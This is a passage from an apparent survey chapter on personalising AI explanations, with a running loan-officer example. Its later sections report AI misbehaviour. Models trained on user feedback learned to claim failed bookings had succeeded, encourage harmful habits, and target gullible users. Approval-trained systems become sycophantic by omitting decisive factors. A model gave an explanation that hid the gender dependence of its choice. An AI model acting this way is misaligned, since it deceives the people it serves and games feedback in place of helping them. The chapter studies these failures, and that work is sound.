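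The researchers tested adaptation on the X-rays with a simulated "doctor" who preferred clinical terms and a simulated "patient" who preferred everyday descriptions, so no real doctor or patient judged the explanations. The speaker learned to use each one's preferred vocabulary from the preference pairs alone, and the listeners' accuracy did not fall.

In the one experiment with people, 40 participants read lists of claims about a bird and chose among five species. The researchers had picked these species partly because the model listeners did well on them. People did better overall with claims from listener-aware speakers, especially one limited to a bird's head, colours and patterns. For the American goldfinch, 6% of people identified the bird from the claims of the speaker that was not listener-aware, 52% from those of the ordinary listener-aware speaker, and 79% from those of the limited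 version. The model listener had scored 100% with the ordinary listener-aware speaker's claims, so it was a poor guide to how people would do.

The order changed for the Wilson's warbler, where the ordinary listener-aware speaker came first with 60%. The version limited to certain topics came last with 36% because it left out the bill, which would have helped. The researchers had chosen topics they thought most people would find easy, so the experiment tested a guess about people in general and did not adapt to any participant.

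### PONTE

Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, let a language model write freely but check what it writes. Separate methods produce the explanation data, and the language model only puts them into words. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to the prediction, and DiCE generates counterfactuals. The system then works in a loop:

1. Preference state. The profile consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, for technicality, verbosity, depth (how far the text describes factors acting together) and actionability (how far it recommends steps). A new user starts with the values for a role, such as patient or clinician.
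2. Narrative. The language model receives the prediction, the explanation data and the four numbers, and writes a text. It can also receive passages from a curated collection of medical or financial documents.
3. Checks. A program compares the numbers in the text with the explanation data and confirms that the text mentions every input the counterfactual changes. A language model then rates the style against the four numbers.
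4. Revision. If the text fails a check, the language model receives a list of the problems and tries again, up to ten times.
5. Feedback. The person comments in their own words. A language model translates the comment into a change between −1 and 1 for each of the four numbers, and the system applies a fifth of that change.

If the officer's technicality setting is 0.5 and she writes that the text is far too technical, her comment might be translated as −1, which lowers the setting to 0.3. One angry comment therefore can't reverse her profile, but she would need to make three such comments to bring the setting to zero.

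Vineis and colleagues tested the system on predictions of diabetes and of loan default. Each cell in the table gives the share of texts that passed when the language model wrote a single draft, followed by the share that passed with the full loop.

| Task and language model | Numbers correct | All changed inputs mentioned | Style on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Kimi-k2.5 | 99% → 100% | 80% → 99% | 96% → 99% |
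| Diabetes, GPT-OSS-20b | 97% → 100% | 95% → 97% | 39% → 94% |
| Loans, Kimi-k2.5 | 99% → 100% | 88% → 98% | 97% → 99% |
| Loans, GPT-OSS-20b | 96% → 100% | 91% → 98% | 86% → 99% |

Successful runs needed fewer than two refinement steps on average, and between 1% and 5% of runs never passed all the checks. The system revises each text until it passes the same checks later used to score it, so the high scores are less impressive than they look. The table does show that a single draft often leaves something out and that a few revisions are usually enough to fix it.

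The check on numbers also has two gaps. It compares the text with the output of SHAP and DiCE, not with the model that made the prediction, so a text that passes will repeat any error those methods make. It also doesn't cover the words around a number, so a text could state the correct contribution for Ruth's income but wrongly describe it as a point in her favour.

The human evaluations were small. In one, three people played assigned roles and commented on texts until the profile came close to the one the researchers had set for that role. This worked in 75% of the diabetes runs and all of the loan runs, and the successful runs took about two rounds. In the other, 17 people played patients, clinicians, loan applicants and bank officers, and rated each text's style as low, medium or high on the four scales. Their ratings differed from the intended level by about half a level on average.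 They recognised technicality best and depth worst.

Most of the 17 also found the texts clear and satisfactory. The nine computer scientists gave the highest ratings, while the four participants from economics or finance were less satisfied and found the texts less useful for seeing what to change. The researchers did not measure faithfulness in either study because their program already enforced it. They asked participants whether the texts helped them understand but did not test their understanding, and no participant used the texts to make a decision.

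### Adapting the prompt

One way to personalise explanations with fewer resources is to change the prompt, the instructions that a language model receives. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with COMPASS, a system that explains plans for dividing tasks between robots and workers, for example on a construction site. Its prompt template has slots for the reader's profile (AI expert, domain expert or non-expert) and for the level of detail, tone and format. COMPASS fills these slots with phrases such as "in a step-by-step list".

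It chooses the phrases with a partially observable Markov decision process, a variant of SNAPE-PM's method in which the reader's attention and understanding are explicitly hidden and the system works with probabilities for each level. It also estimates how likely readers with a given profile are to accept each option:

(accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

In a demonstration, AI experts had accepted paragraph explanations 29 times and rejected them 8 times, giving an estimated acceptance probability of 0.77. After more feedback, the counts were 34 and 57, the estimate fell to 0.38, and COMPASS switched to a list. The counts are pooled across everyone with the same profile, so one expert's explanation changed because other experts had rejected theirs. Only the estimates of attention and understanding are specific to the individual, and Vázquez and colleagues assume a suitable predictor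 for them is available.

In a survey, 32 people each read an explanation, chose the level of detail, tone and format they wanted, and then rated a second explanation written to those settings. For the construction plan, the 15 AI experts raised 21 of their 45 ratings and lowered 10, while the four domain experts lowered 7 of their 12. Because participants picked the settings themselves, the survey tested an adaptable system, not the inference that makes COMPASS adaptive. The first explanation was meant to be detailed for 19 people, but 12 of them described it as a summary.

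In a second survey, five computer scientists tried to tell which profile each of 72 explanations was for. They were right in 49.8% of responses for the construction plan and 62.4% for an agricultural one, while random choice among the three profiles would give 33.3%. They recognised explanations for non-experts least often, in 36.7% of responses for construction and 23.3% for agriculture. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that terms such as "Pareto optimality", which come from the plans themselves, made every explanation look technical. If so, the prompt changed the tone of the explanations but left in content that a non-expert would struggle with.

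These percentages call for some caution. The set contained every combination of settings, including explanations for non-experts in a formal, technical tone, so some were bound to confuse the raters. The results for the three profiles in the construction case average 45.2%, not 49.8%, although each profile had the same number of explanations, and the paper does not explain the difference. Most importantly, an outsider's guess about the intended reader does not show whether that reader would understand the text.

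### Assistants with stored memory

A conversational assistant can adapt its explanations without a separate explanation module. An assistant with stored memory keeps notes from earlier conversations, such as "works as a loan officer" or "prefers short answers". When the officer asks a new question, the software sends the relevant notes to the language model along with it. A request to explain Ruth's refusal then produces a short answer in lending terms, without any change to the model itself. The notes serve as the profile, and the model chooses the explanation's content and wording in a single step.

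This is convenient, but the arrangement doesn't supply the explanation data that PONTE checks its texts against. If the assistant has only Ruth's file and the bank's refusal, it can only guess what led to the lending model's decision, however much it has learned about the officer.

A second problem arises when the assistant makes the recommendation itself, because the notes are then input to the decision as well as the explanation. If a note records that the officer dislikes counting a single missed payment against an applicant, the assistant may recommend approving Ruth for that reason, which is a form of sycophancy.

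*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) proposes handling correctness and tone separately in this kind of model. One training stage improves the decision and its explanation together, and separate small add-on components called adapters adjust the wording for each audience.

### Why a fluent account can be wrong

A language model explains its own decision the same way it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. If it has just answered "refuse" to a loan application, a likely continuation gives the reasons people usually give for refusing loans. This process doesn't guarantee that those reasons match the computation that led to "refuse".

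One way to test such a self-explanation is to have the model predict its own behaviour. Suppose a language model refuses Ruth and is then told to make the smallest change to her file that would get her approved. If it refuses the changed file too, its account of its decision was wrong. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on ten openly available models, using film reviews and pairs of sentences. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

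When the model was prompted to identify the key reasons first, its changes more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but they reversed the model's decision less often. Instructions that make an explanation seem more natural to a reader can therefore make it less faithful, which is a risk for personalised explanations.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two respects. Five other language models saw the first answer and predicted the second, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

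gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. All 18 models had a positive gain, between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those a different model wrote for the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack. But this advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that any capable model could have supplied.

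Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation gave readers no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

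*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, partly because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this variation affected their results. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer could have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. Randomness accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it. A larger limitation for adaptive systems is that the models had no profile of the reader in either this experiment or the one by Kalyvas and colleagues, so the results do not show how much a stored profile reduces faithfulness.

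Training does not easily solve the problem. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models that had learned to identify the factors behind their decisions still struggled to mention those factors when explaining the decisions.

Luo (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguishes explanations that cite factors that didn't influence the decision from those that omit factors that did. To fix omissions, Luo proposes removing everything the explanation doesn't cite from the input and asking the model again. If an assistant says it refused Ruth a loan only because of her debts, the program deletes her income and payment history and requests a new decision. Across two datasets, this made explanations more faithful than instructing the model to be faithful did. But the method works by changing the decision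 to fit the explanation, and a bank is unlikely to want to decide on a loan without looking at the applicant's income.

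## What the system should optimise: approval, comprehension or good decisions

An adaptive explanation system learns to give whatever explanations best raise its objective, the quantity it is designed to increase. This is true whether it selects explanations or has a language model write them. If the bank uses the loan officer's thumbs-up as the objective, the system learns to show her what she likes, which may be quite different from what it would learn to show her if the objective were her test answers or the quality of her decisions.

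Tintarev and Masthoff showed in 2012, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, that personalised explanations could raise satisfaction but were less effective, meaning that they gave people a less accurate idea of how much they would like an item. They tested short explanations of films and cameras, some of which concentrated on the features each person cared about. To measure effectiveness, they compared a person's rating after reading the explanation with a second rating after learning more about the item or trying it. If someone expects to give a film 8 out of 10 and gives it 5 after watching it, the explanation has oversold the film by three points.

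This may be because the features people care about can be poor indicators of quality. An actor's fan will be pleased to read that he is in the film, but the actor also appears in bad films.

People sometimes prefer explanations that are harder to read. In 2014, Gedikli, Jannach and Ge compared ten kinds of explanation for film recommendations. Two were tag clouds, which display descriptive words in different sizes, and one of these also marked the words according to the person's own tastes. The tag clouds took more effort to read, but they raised satisfaction and made the system seem more transparent. Satisfaction and perceived transparency are both opinions, though, and neither shows whether people choose better films.

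### A car that gives bad advice

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) studied the same conflict in a task where mistakes are easy to count. Participants guided a simulated self-driving car through a city on a seven-by-seven grid. At each intersection they saw a suggested direction with an explanation, then chose which way to go. Roadblocks left a single best route and moved before every trip, so participants couldn't memorise the route.

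About 30% of the time, the suggestion was the opposite of the best direction. Participants could detect these wrong suggestions by reading the explanation carefully. Explanations for correct suggestions mentioned only the route or obstacles on it, such as a construction site, while those for wrong suggestions cited something irrelevant, such as a claim that clear skies could impair the car's cameras. The researchers told participants this rule in advance and measured inappropriate compliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. After each intersection, they also asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they wanted more explanations of that kind.

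In the first study, thirty people made nine trips each, three with each form of explanation: a sentence, an image with the important areas highlighted, and a decision tree. They ranked sentences first, images second and trees last. Sentences also led to less inappropriate compliance than images (p = 0.002). Trees took longest to read, but people who used them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the previous decision was wrong.

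Participants did not perform best with their favourite form of explanation. When Silva and colleagues grouped them by favourite form, the groups' performance did not differ significantly. This is fairly weak evidence that preference and performance are unrelated, because most of the 30 participants favoured sentences, which left few in the other groups. But the result still led the researchers to want a system that tracks preference and performance separately.

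### The balancing rule

For each person, their system keeps two sets of probabilities over the three forms. The first, d_P, reflects preference and comes from the yes-or-no answers. The second, d_T, reflects performance on the task and comes from the mistakes the person has made with each form. At every intersection the system mixes the two:

d = λ·d_P + (1 − λ)·d_T

The system then draws the form of the next explanation at random from d. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the person's preferences count.

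Suppose someone likes sentences but makes the fewest mistakes with trees.

| | Sentence | Image | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, d_P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Performance, d_T | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mixture when λ = 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Mixture when λ = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

When λ is 0.9, this person will probably see a sentence. When it is 0.1, a tree is the most likely choice, although a sentence still appears about one time in four.

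The system sets λ by predicting which direction the person will take. A neural network, trained on earlier participants and adjusted to the current one, estimates the probability of each direction. If the most likely direction is correct, λ equals its probability. If it is wrong, λ equals one minus its probability. For example, λ is 0.9 when the network gives the correct turn a 90% probability, and 0.1 when it gives a particular wrong turn a 90% probability.

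This works well when the prediction is confident, but it goes wrong at intersections with three exits when confidence is low. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 40% to the correct direction and 35% and 25% to the other two. Then λ is 0.4. If it instead assigns 35% to the correct direction and 40% to a wrong one, λ rises to 0.6, so the system gives preferences more weight just as a mistake becomes more likely. Setting λ to the probability of the correct direction in every case would avoid this.

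A more serious obstacle to using the rule outside the simulator is that it requires knowing the correct direction. In the simulator, the system had the best route and gave wrong advice by design. A bank doesn't already know the correct decision on Ruth's loan, which is why it needs an officer to check the model's recommendation.

### What balancing achieved

Sixty people took part in the second study. Some participants in the first study had memorised the correct explanations, so the researchers made all three forms more complicated and raised the number of possible sentences from 6 to 47. Each person made three trips with the balanced method and three with one of four alternatives. The comparison with the performance-only method had 24 participants, and the other three had 12 each.

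| Alternative to the balanced method | Yes-or-no ratings during the task | Preference expressed afterwards | Inappropriate compliance | Steps beyond the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Alternative rated higher (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.12) | Alternative worse (p = 0.02) | Alternative worse (p = 0.04) |
| Performance only | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
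| Random choice of form | No significant difference | Balanced method preferred (p = 0.04) | Alternative worse (p = 0.03) | No significant difference |
| Sentences for everyone | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The comparison with the preferences-only method matters most for adaptive explanation. That method was built to get more yes answers, and it did, but it also led people to accept more wrong advice and take longer routes. An operator who watched only the ratings would have judged it the better system.

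Silva and colleagues go further and argue that participants cared more about doing well than about getting the explanations they asked for. They point out that people who used the preferences-only method rated it lower afterwards, despite answering yes during the task. If they are right, asking people at the end of a task would partly correct misleading ratings. But the difference in those later ratings was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between the balanced and performance-only methods.

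They also conclude that balanced personalisation will not do worse than the best single form in a new task, because it did not differ significantly from giving everyone sentences. Twelve people are too few to show that, since a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. The result also gives designers little reason to build the more complicated system if a 30-person study can identify a good default for everyone.

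The significant results need caution too. The four comparisons involved about 20 tests, and we would expect one to pass the 5% threshold by luck. Five did, so luck is unlikely to explain them all, but any one of them could be a fluke. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and most participants were university students.

Some people also complied inappropriately despite recognising that the explanation was flawed. If the destination lay to the left, they turned left because they hoped the direct way would be open this time. No form of explanation can fully prevent such choices.

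### Accepting and rejecting advice

Most research on AI-assisted decisions uses "over-reliance" to mean following incorrect advice. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) discusses a definition of appropriate reliance that covers both errors. It requires that a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

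A system that optimises only one of these can make decisions worse. Suppose the loan officer handles 100 files, and the model's recommendation is right in 80 of them and wrong in 20. With one type of explanation, she accepts 78 of the right recommendations and 15 of the wrong ones, so she makes 83 correct decisions. With another, she becomes suspicious of the model and accepts 66 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Her inappropriate compliance falls from 75% to 25%, but she makes only 81 correct decisions.

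The measures also depend on what researchers count. *Adjust for Trust* asks people for their own decision first and looks only at cases where it differs from the AI's. Someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI would therefore not count as over-reliant. Silva and colleagues count every wrong suggestion that a person follows, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those from a study like *Adjust for Trust*.

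People's opinions of the adviser are no substitute for either measure, and neither is their comprehension. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists judged identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. In the sentence-order experiment, comprehension improved without a detectable change in acceptance.

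### Accuracy now or skill later

An operator who wants good decisions also has to specify over what period. An officer who always gets the answer from the model may decide well today but learn nothing that would help her catch its errors next year.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on each of these goals. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals and medical conditions. On each question, the system could offer one of four types of help:

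- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation, such as the fact that pilates supports flexibility
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation on request.

Reinforcement learning is a method by which a program learns which actions bring the most reward. It is offline when the program learns from records of past behaviour and doesn't experiment on new users. The records here came from 142 people who had received the different types of help more or less at random. The reward was

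r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly, and d is the score on a later question on the same topic without help. In this formula λ is the weight on learning, so it has nothing to do with the λ in the balancing rule.

Suppose people who get a recommendation answer 90% of current questions correctly but only 55% of later ones, while people who get only an explanation answer 75% correctly now and 72% later. With λ = 0, only current accuracy counts, and the recommendation scores higher, at 0.90 against 0.75. With λ = 1, only later accuracy counts, and the explanation scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.55. When both count equally, the explanation is slightly ahead, at 0.735 against 0.725.

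The system keeps an estimate Q of the reward for each type of help in each situation, and revises it after every recorded answer:

new Q = old Q + α(r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

α sets the size of the revision, and γ sets the weight given to rewards from later questions. The researchers set γ to zero for the version that optimised immediate accuracy. In that version, if Q is 0.60 and α is 0.1, a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.64 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.54. In effect, the system learns how often people were right with each type of help in each situation, and picks the type with the highest success rate.

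A situation combined the topic, whether the AI's recommendation was correct, the person's record so far, their initial knowledge, and whether they were high or low in Need for Cognition. There were 64 situations, so the four types of help made 256 combinations. The 142 people made 3,408 decisions in the part of the study that offered help, an average of about 13 per combination, so many of the estimates must have been rough.

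### Results for accuracy and learning

Buçinca and colleagues tested the trained versions on 316 new people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people with the accuracy-optimised version made more correct decisions than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the first, participants high in Need for Cognition reached 75% accuracy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, those low in Need for Cognition reached 77%, compared with 73% for the AI alone. In this field, people working with an AI rarely do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

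However, the system knew on every question whether the AI's recommendation was correct, and it often withheld help when the recommendation was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this knowledge is unrealistic. A deployed system would have to rely on the AI's estimate of its uncertainty, which will sometimes be low when the AI is wrong, so the gains would probably shrink.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in Need for Cognition did better on the later questions with the learning-optimised version than with the accuracy-optimised one. The larger second experiment did not replicate this result, and the learning-optimised version did not significantly beat the ordinary recommendation with an explanation in either experiment. The researchers suggest that the second experiment gave people too little practice, with 15 assisted questions compared with 21 in the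 first. They also note that the explanations taught facts about exercise but not how to weigh one goal against another.

Comprehension and good decisions can conflict. In the second experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more when they always saw an explanation alone than when they always saw one with a recommendation, but they also went along with the AI more often when it was wrong. When the AI favoured the worse option, its explanation was true but irrelevant. For example, a participant choosing exercises for someone who wants to become more flexible might read that running gives the most intense exercise that person can manage. The participant could learn this fact and still choose the wrong exercises because of it.

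Participants' sense of how much they had learned was also unreliable. In the second experiment, those high in Need for Cognition believed they had learned more with the accuracy-optimised version than with the learning-optimised one, although their test scores did not differ significantly. But liking and benefit do not always conflict. In the first experiment, each group trusted the constant recommendations less than the version that served it better, and people low in Need for Cognition who enjoyed the task more also learned more.

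Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, says this work has implications for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which require human oversight of high-stakes systems on the assumption that people will correct the AI's errors. If people tend to accept wrong advice, adding an officer to the process may do little for Ruth unless the bank also designs how the officer and the model work together.

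### Adapting to people who accept too much

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) adapt the assistance to how much each person overrelies on the AI. They measured overreliance during the task because personality questionnaires had predicted it poorly.

Participants played doctors who had 20 minutes to treat as many alien patients as possible by solving logic puzzles. The researchers inserted probe questions with deliberately wrong recommendations to find out who was over-reliant. Two well-chosen probes were enough to predict with over 90% accuracy whether a person would fall in the more or less over-reliant half of the group.

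The system then chose whether to show a recommendation before the participant's own decision, after it, or not at all. It was designed not to show over-reliant people a recommendation when the AI was uncertain. Less over-reliant people could still see one, because they tended to check it and could use even a wrong suggestion to reach the answer faster. Personalisation improved the accuracy of the over-reliant group and made little difference to the others.

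This is a better basis for personalisation than a liking for charts or sentences, because it is tied to a mistake the system is trying to prevent. But a probe deliberately misleads the user. A bank could not put one in Ruth's real file, though it could use old files with known answers in a training session and tell officers beforehand that some recommendations would be wrong. Swaroop and colleagues also expect how often a person accepts bad advice to change with the task, so an officer who checks loan recommendations carefully may still accept bad advice about fraud. They also found signs that how people use advice depends on the kind of help they saw first, so measuring a person's reliance on advice could change it.

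In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a contextual bandit to learn which kind of support to give each person, such as a language model's prediction or the consensus of experts. In computational experiments, they identify the patterns of expertise for which a personal rule beats one rule for everyone. An officer who judges salaried applicants well but struggles with the self-employed could benefit from different support for each group, but a common rule may do just as well for an officer who is equally good at both.

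### When nobody knows the right answer

In all these studies, the researchers could score decisions because they knew the correct answers. A bank learns whether approved applicants repay, perhaps years later, but it never learns whether Ruth would have repaid a loan it refused her.

A system that optimises decisions can go wrong if it counts only the defaults among the loans a bank officer approves. An explanation that makes her more cautious will lower that number, even if she starts refusing many people who would have repaid. The system would then learn to favour alarming explanations. The bank can add a penalty for refusals, but it has to decide how many refused loans that would have been repaid are as bad as one default, and applicants might well choose a different number.

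Practice files, or files that several experienced officers have judged independently, give faster feedback and include refused applicants. This feedback is only as reliable as the officers' judgements, and there will be much less of it than click data. Operators are therefore tempted to let the system learn from approval, but that also encourages feedback gaming, in which the system learns behaviour that improves its feedback without helping the person.

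### Easy to understand and easy to misread

Comprehension looks like a reasonable compromise between approval and good decisions, because a designer can test it immediately without knowing which decision was right. But the test's coverage matters. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested both whether people understood the information in an explanation and whether they noticed what was missing.

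One study showed 200 people explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough for every explanation to be completely faithful, so any misunderstanding came from the reader. The study used four types of explanation: feature importance for the whole model, a chart showing how the prediction changes as two features vary, a counterfactual, and the model's full structure. For each type, participants judged one statement that the explanation confirmed or contradicted and one that it could not settle, for which the right answer was always "cannot infer from the explanation".

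| Type of explanation | Correct about what it said |
|---|---|
| Chart of two features | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Full model structure | 50% |

Participants did much worse on the statements that the explanations could not settle. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. They did significantly worse with each of the other types. People understood the chart and feature importance best, but these were also among the types they most often read too much into. For example, after seeing which features mattered most to the model overall, many thought they could tell whether raising a particular feature would raise the predicted risk.

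People who misread an explanation were also more confident in their answers than people who recognised its limits. A system that asked users how sure they were that they had understood would therefore get some of its highest confidence ratings from people it had misled. Participants found the chart and feature importance easier to understand than the other two types, so a system that learned from ratings of clarity would favour those two.

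Part of the effect may come from the test. People often assume that a question has a definite answer, so they may hesitate to choose "cannot infer". Some may also have relied on the common knowledge that a higher body mass index goes with a higher risk of diabetes. The statements also differed between types of explanation, and some may have been harder than others. But readers bring the same assumptions and knowledge to explanations outside experiments, so the misreadings can still do harm.

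Ruth could make this mistake. According to the counterfactual, she would have got the loan with debt payments of €300. She might conclude that her debts were the main reason for the refusal, although compared with the average applicant she lost more points on income than on debts. The counterfactual is true and useful, but it doesn't show which factor mattered most. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating such limits explicitly and adding a second explanation that supplies the missing information. A comprehension test used as an objective should include questions that the explanation doesn't answer, or the system will learn to favour explanations that feel complete.

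### Why preferences still matter

Even if ratings are a poor guide, the most practical objection to ignoring preferences and showing everyone whatever produces the best decisions is that people have to read an explanation before it can help them. When Buçinca and colleagues offered help behind a button, people low in Need for Cognition opened it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those high in the trait.

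Suppose an officer catches 80% of the model's errors when she reads a decision tree, 50% when she reads a comparison with similar applicants, and none when she skips the explanation. If she prefers comparisons, and reads 90% of them but only 40% of the trees, she catches 45% of errors with comparisons and 32% with trees. The explanation she prefers is then the better one, although she would do better on a comprehension test with the tree. Experiments tend to hide this effect because they pay people to be attentive. Silva and colleagues' participants received $20 for a session of 60 to 75 minutes, and an explanation appeared at every intersection whether they wanted it or not.

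Accessibility needs matter more than ordinary preferences. Silva and colleagues mention people who cannot use explanations in language and need images instead, while a highlighted image is useless to someone who is blind. If such a person asks for another form, the system should remove the unusable one from its candidates. A balancing rule that only lowers that form's probability would still show it occasionally, most often when the predicted chance of a mistake was high.

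An officer who keeps asking for short sentences but keeps getting trees has lost some control over her work, even if her decisions improve. Buçinca and colleagues draw on self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, to argue that systems should also serve people's need to feel competent, along with goals such as autonomy and contact with colleagues. An officer may reasonably choose to practise difficult cases without help and accept being slower for a month, and a system that optimises her accuracy today would overrule that choice.

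How much weight a person's preference deserves depends partly on whom a mistake would harm. If Ruth prefers a short letter to a detailed one, she risks missing something herself, and the bank can offer her the rest on request. If the officer overlooks more of the model's errors with the explanation she prefers, the harm falls on the applicants, who had no say in how her screen looks.

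## How learning from approval produces flattering and selective explanations

A system that learns from a loan officer's thumbs-up can come to flatter her even though nobody designed it to. She approves of an explanation partly because it helps her understand the decision and partly because it agrees with what she already thinks. A thumbs-up doesn't record how much each reason mattered, so the system learns to provide both, and agreement is often easier to provide. This leads to sycophancy, which is agreeing with or pleasing the user even when that makes the explanation less accurate. A provider could also slant explanations on purpose, but an honest user and a system that repeats whatever she rewards are enough to produce sycophancy.

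### Two true explanations, one of them selective

Suppose the officer thinks it unfair to hold a single missed payment against an applicant. For Ruth's file the system has two candidate explanations, which both compare her with the average applicant:

- Explanation A: Ruth lost 12 points on income and 4 on debt payments.
- Explanation B: Ruth lost 12 points on income, 11 on the missed payment and 4 on debt payments.

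Say that A scores 0.4 for understanding and 0.9 for agreement, and that B scores 0.8 and 0.2. The officer's approval gives the system a reward of

reward = understanding + b × agreement

where b is how much agreement counts for her. A earns 0.4 + 0.9b and B earns 0.8 + 0.2b, so A wins once b exceeds 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The officer can therefore care considerably more about understanding than about agreement and still teach the system to give her the worse explanation. The system never has to estimate b, or know that the officer has an opinion about missed payments. It only has to find that explanations without them get more approval. Because it learns about each person separately, a colleague whose b is 0.3 would get explanation B for the same applicant.

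Every statement in A is true, so a program that checks each one against the lending model would pass it. But A omits how recently Ruth missed a payment, which was enough to decide the case. If her last missed payment had been 20 months ago, the average for applicants, she would have had 48 points and got the loan. If the missed payment was the bank's mistake, an officer who reads only A has no reason to look for it.

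To catch the omission, the bank needs a rule about what an explanation must contain. It could require an explanation to mention every factor that would have reversed the decision if that factor had been average. For Ruth, those factors are income and the missed payment. PONTE has a narrower rule, which checks that a text mentions every input the counterfactual changes. If the counterfactual changed only Ruth's debts, explanation A would pass that check too.

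### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a language model more sycophantic. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older alternative to DPO that uses a separate reward model. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from the original. In the ideal case, the training multiplies the original probability of each response y by a weight and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

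new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(βr(y))

Here r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the training. A larger β moves the model further from the original, the reverse of its effect in the DPO formula.

Suppose the model starts by writing A and B equally often, and that b is 1, so A's reward is 1.3 and B's is 1.0. Training raises the share of A to 57% with β = 1, 82% with β = 5, and 95% with β = 10. If b were 0.3, training with β = 5 would instead cut the share of A to 28%. The same procedure can therefore reduce flattery or make it nearly universal, depending on which explanation has the slightly higher reward.

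Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that sycophancy rises exactly when, among the original model's responses, those that agree with a false belief have higher weights on average. When training is weak, this happens if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When training is strong, a few flattering responses with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh the rest, so average rewards can be misleading. How often the model gives an explanation after training also depends on how often it gave it before. If the model wrote explanation A only 1% of the time at first, training with β = 5 would raise that to only about 4%. In the researchers' computational experiments, rewards were often higher for agreement, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration.

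Their remedy subtracts from the reward the smallest penalty for agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the example, taking 0.3 off the reward for A leaves the two explanations equally likely. The remedy does not remove sycophancy the model started with, and it requires a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement. A detector that looks for endorsements of false beliefs could easily miss explanation A, which says nothing false.

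### Training that finds the easiest users to game

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, seem to have been the first to demonstrate that training on user feedback can single out the people who are easiest to game. To study this kind of feedback gaming, the researchers took a small language model that already had safety training, let simulated users rate its replies, retrained it on the ratings, and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in four settings:

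- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the negative consequences.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

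In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users gameable, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. A model can earn the highest reward from both groups only by adapting to each person. An adaptive explanation system could do the same, because it keeps a profile of each user. If one officer in fifty rewards explanations that omit missed payments, the system can learn to omit those payments only for her.

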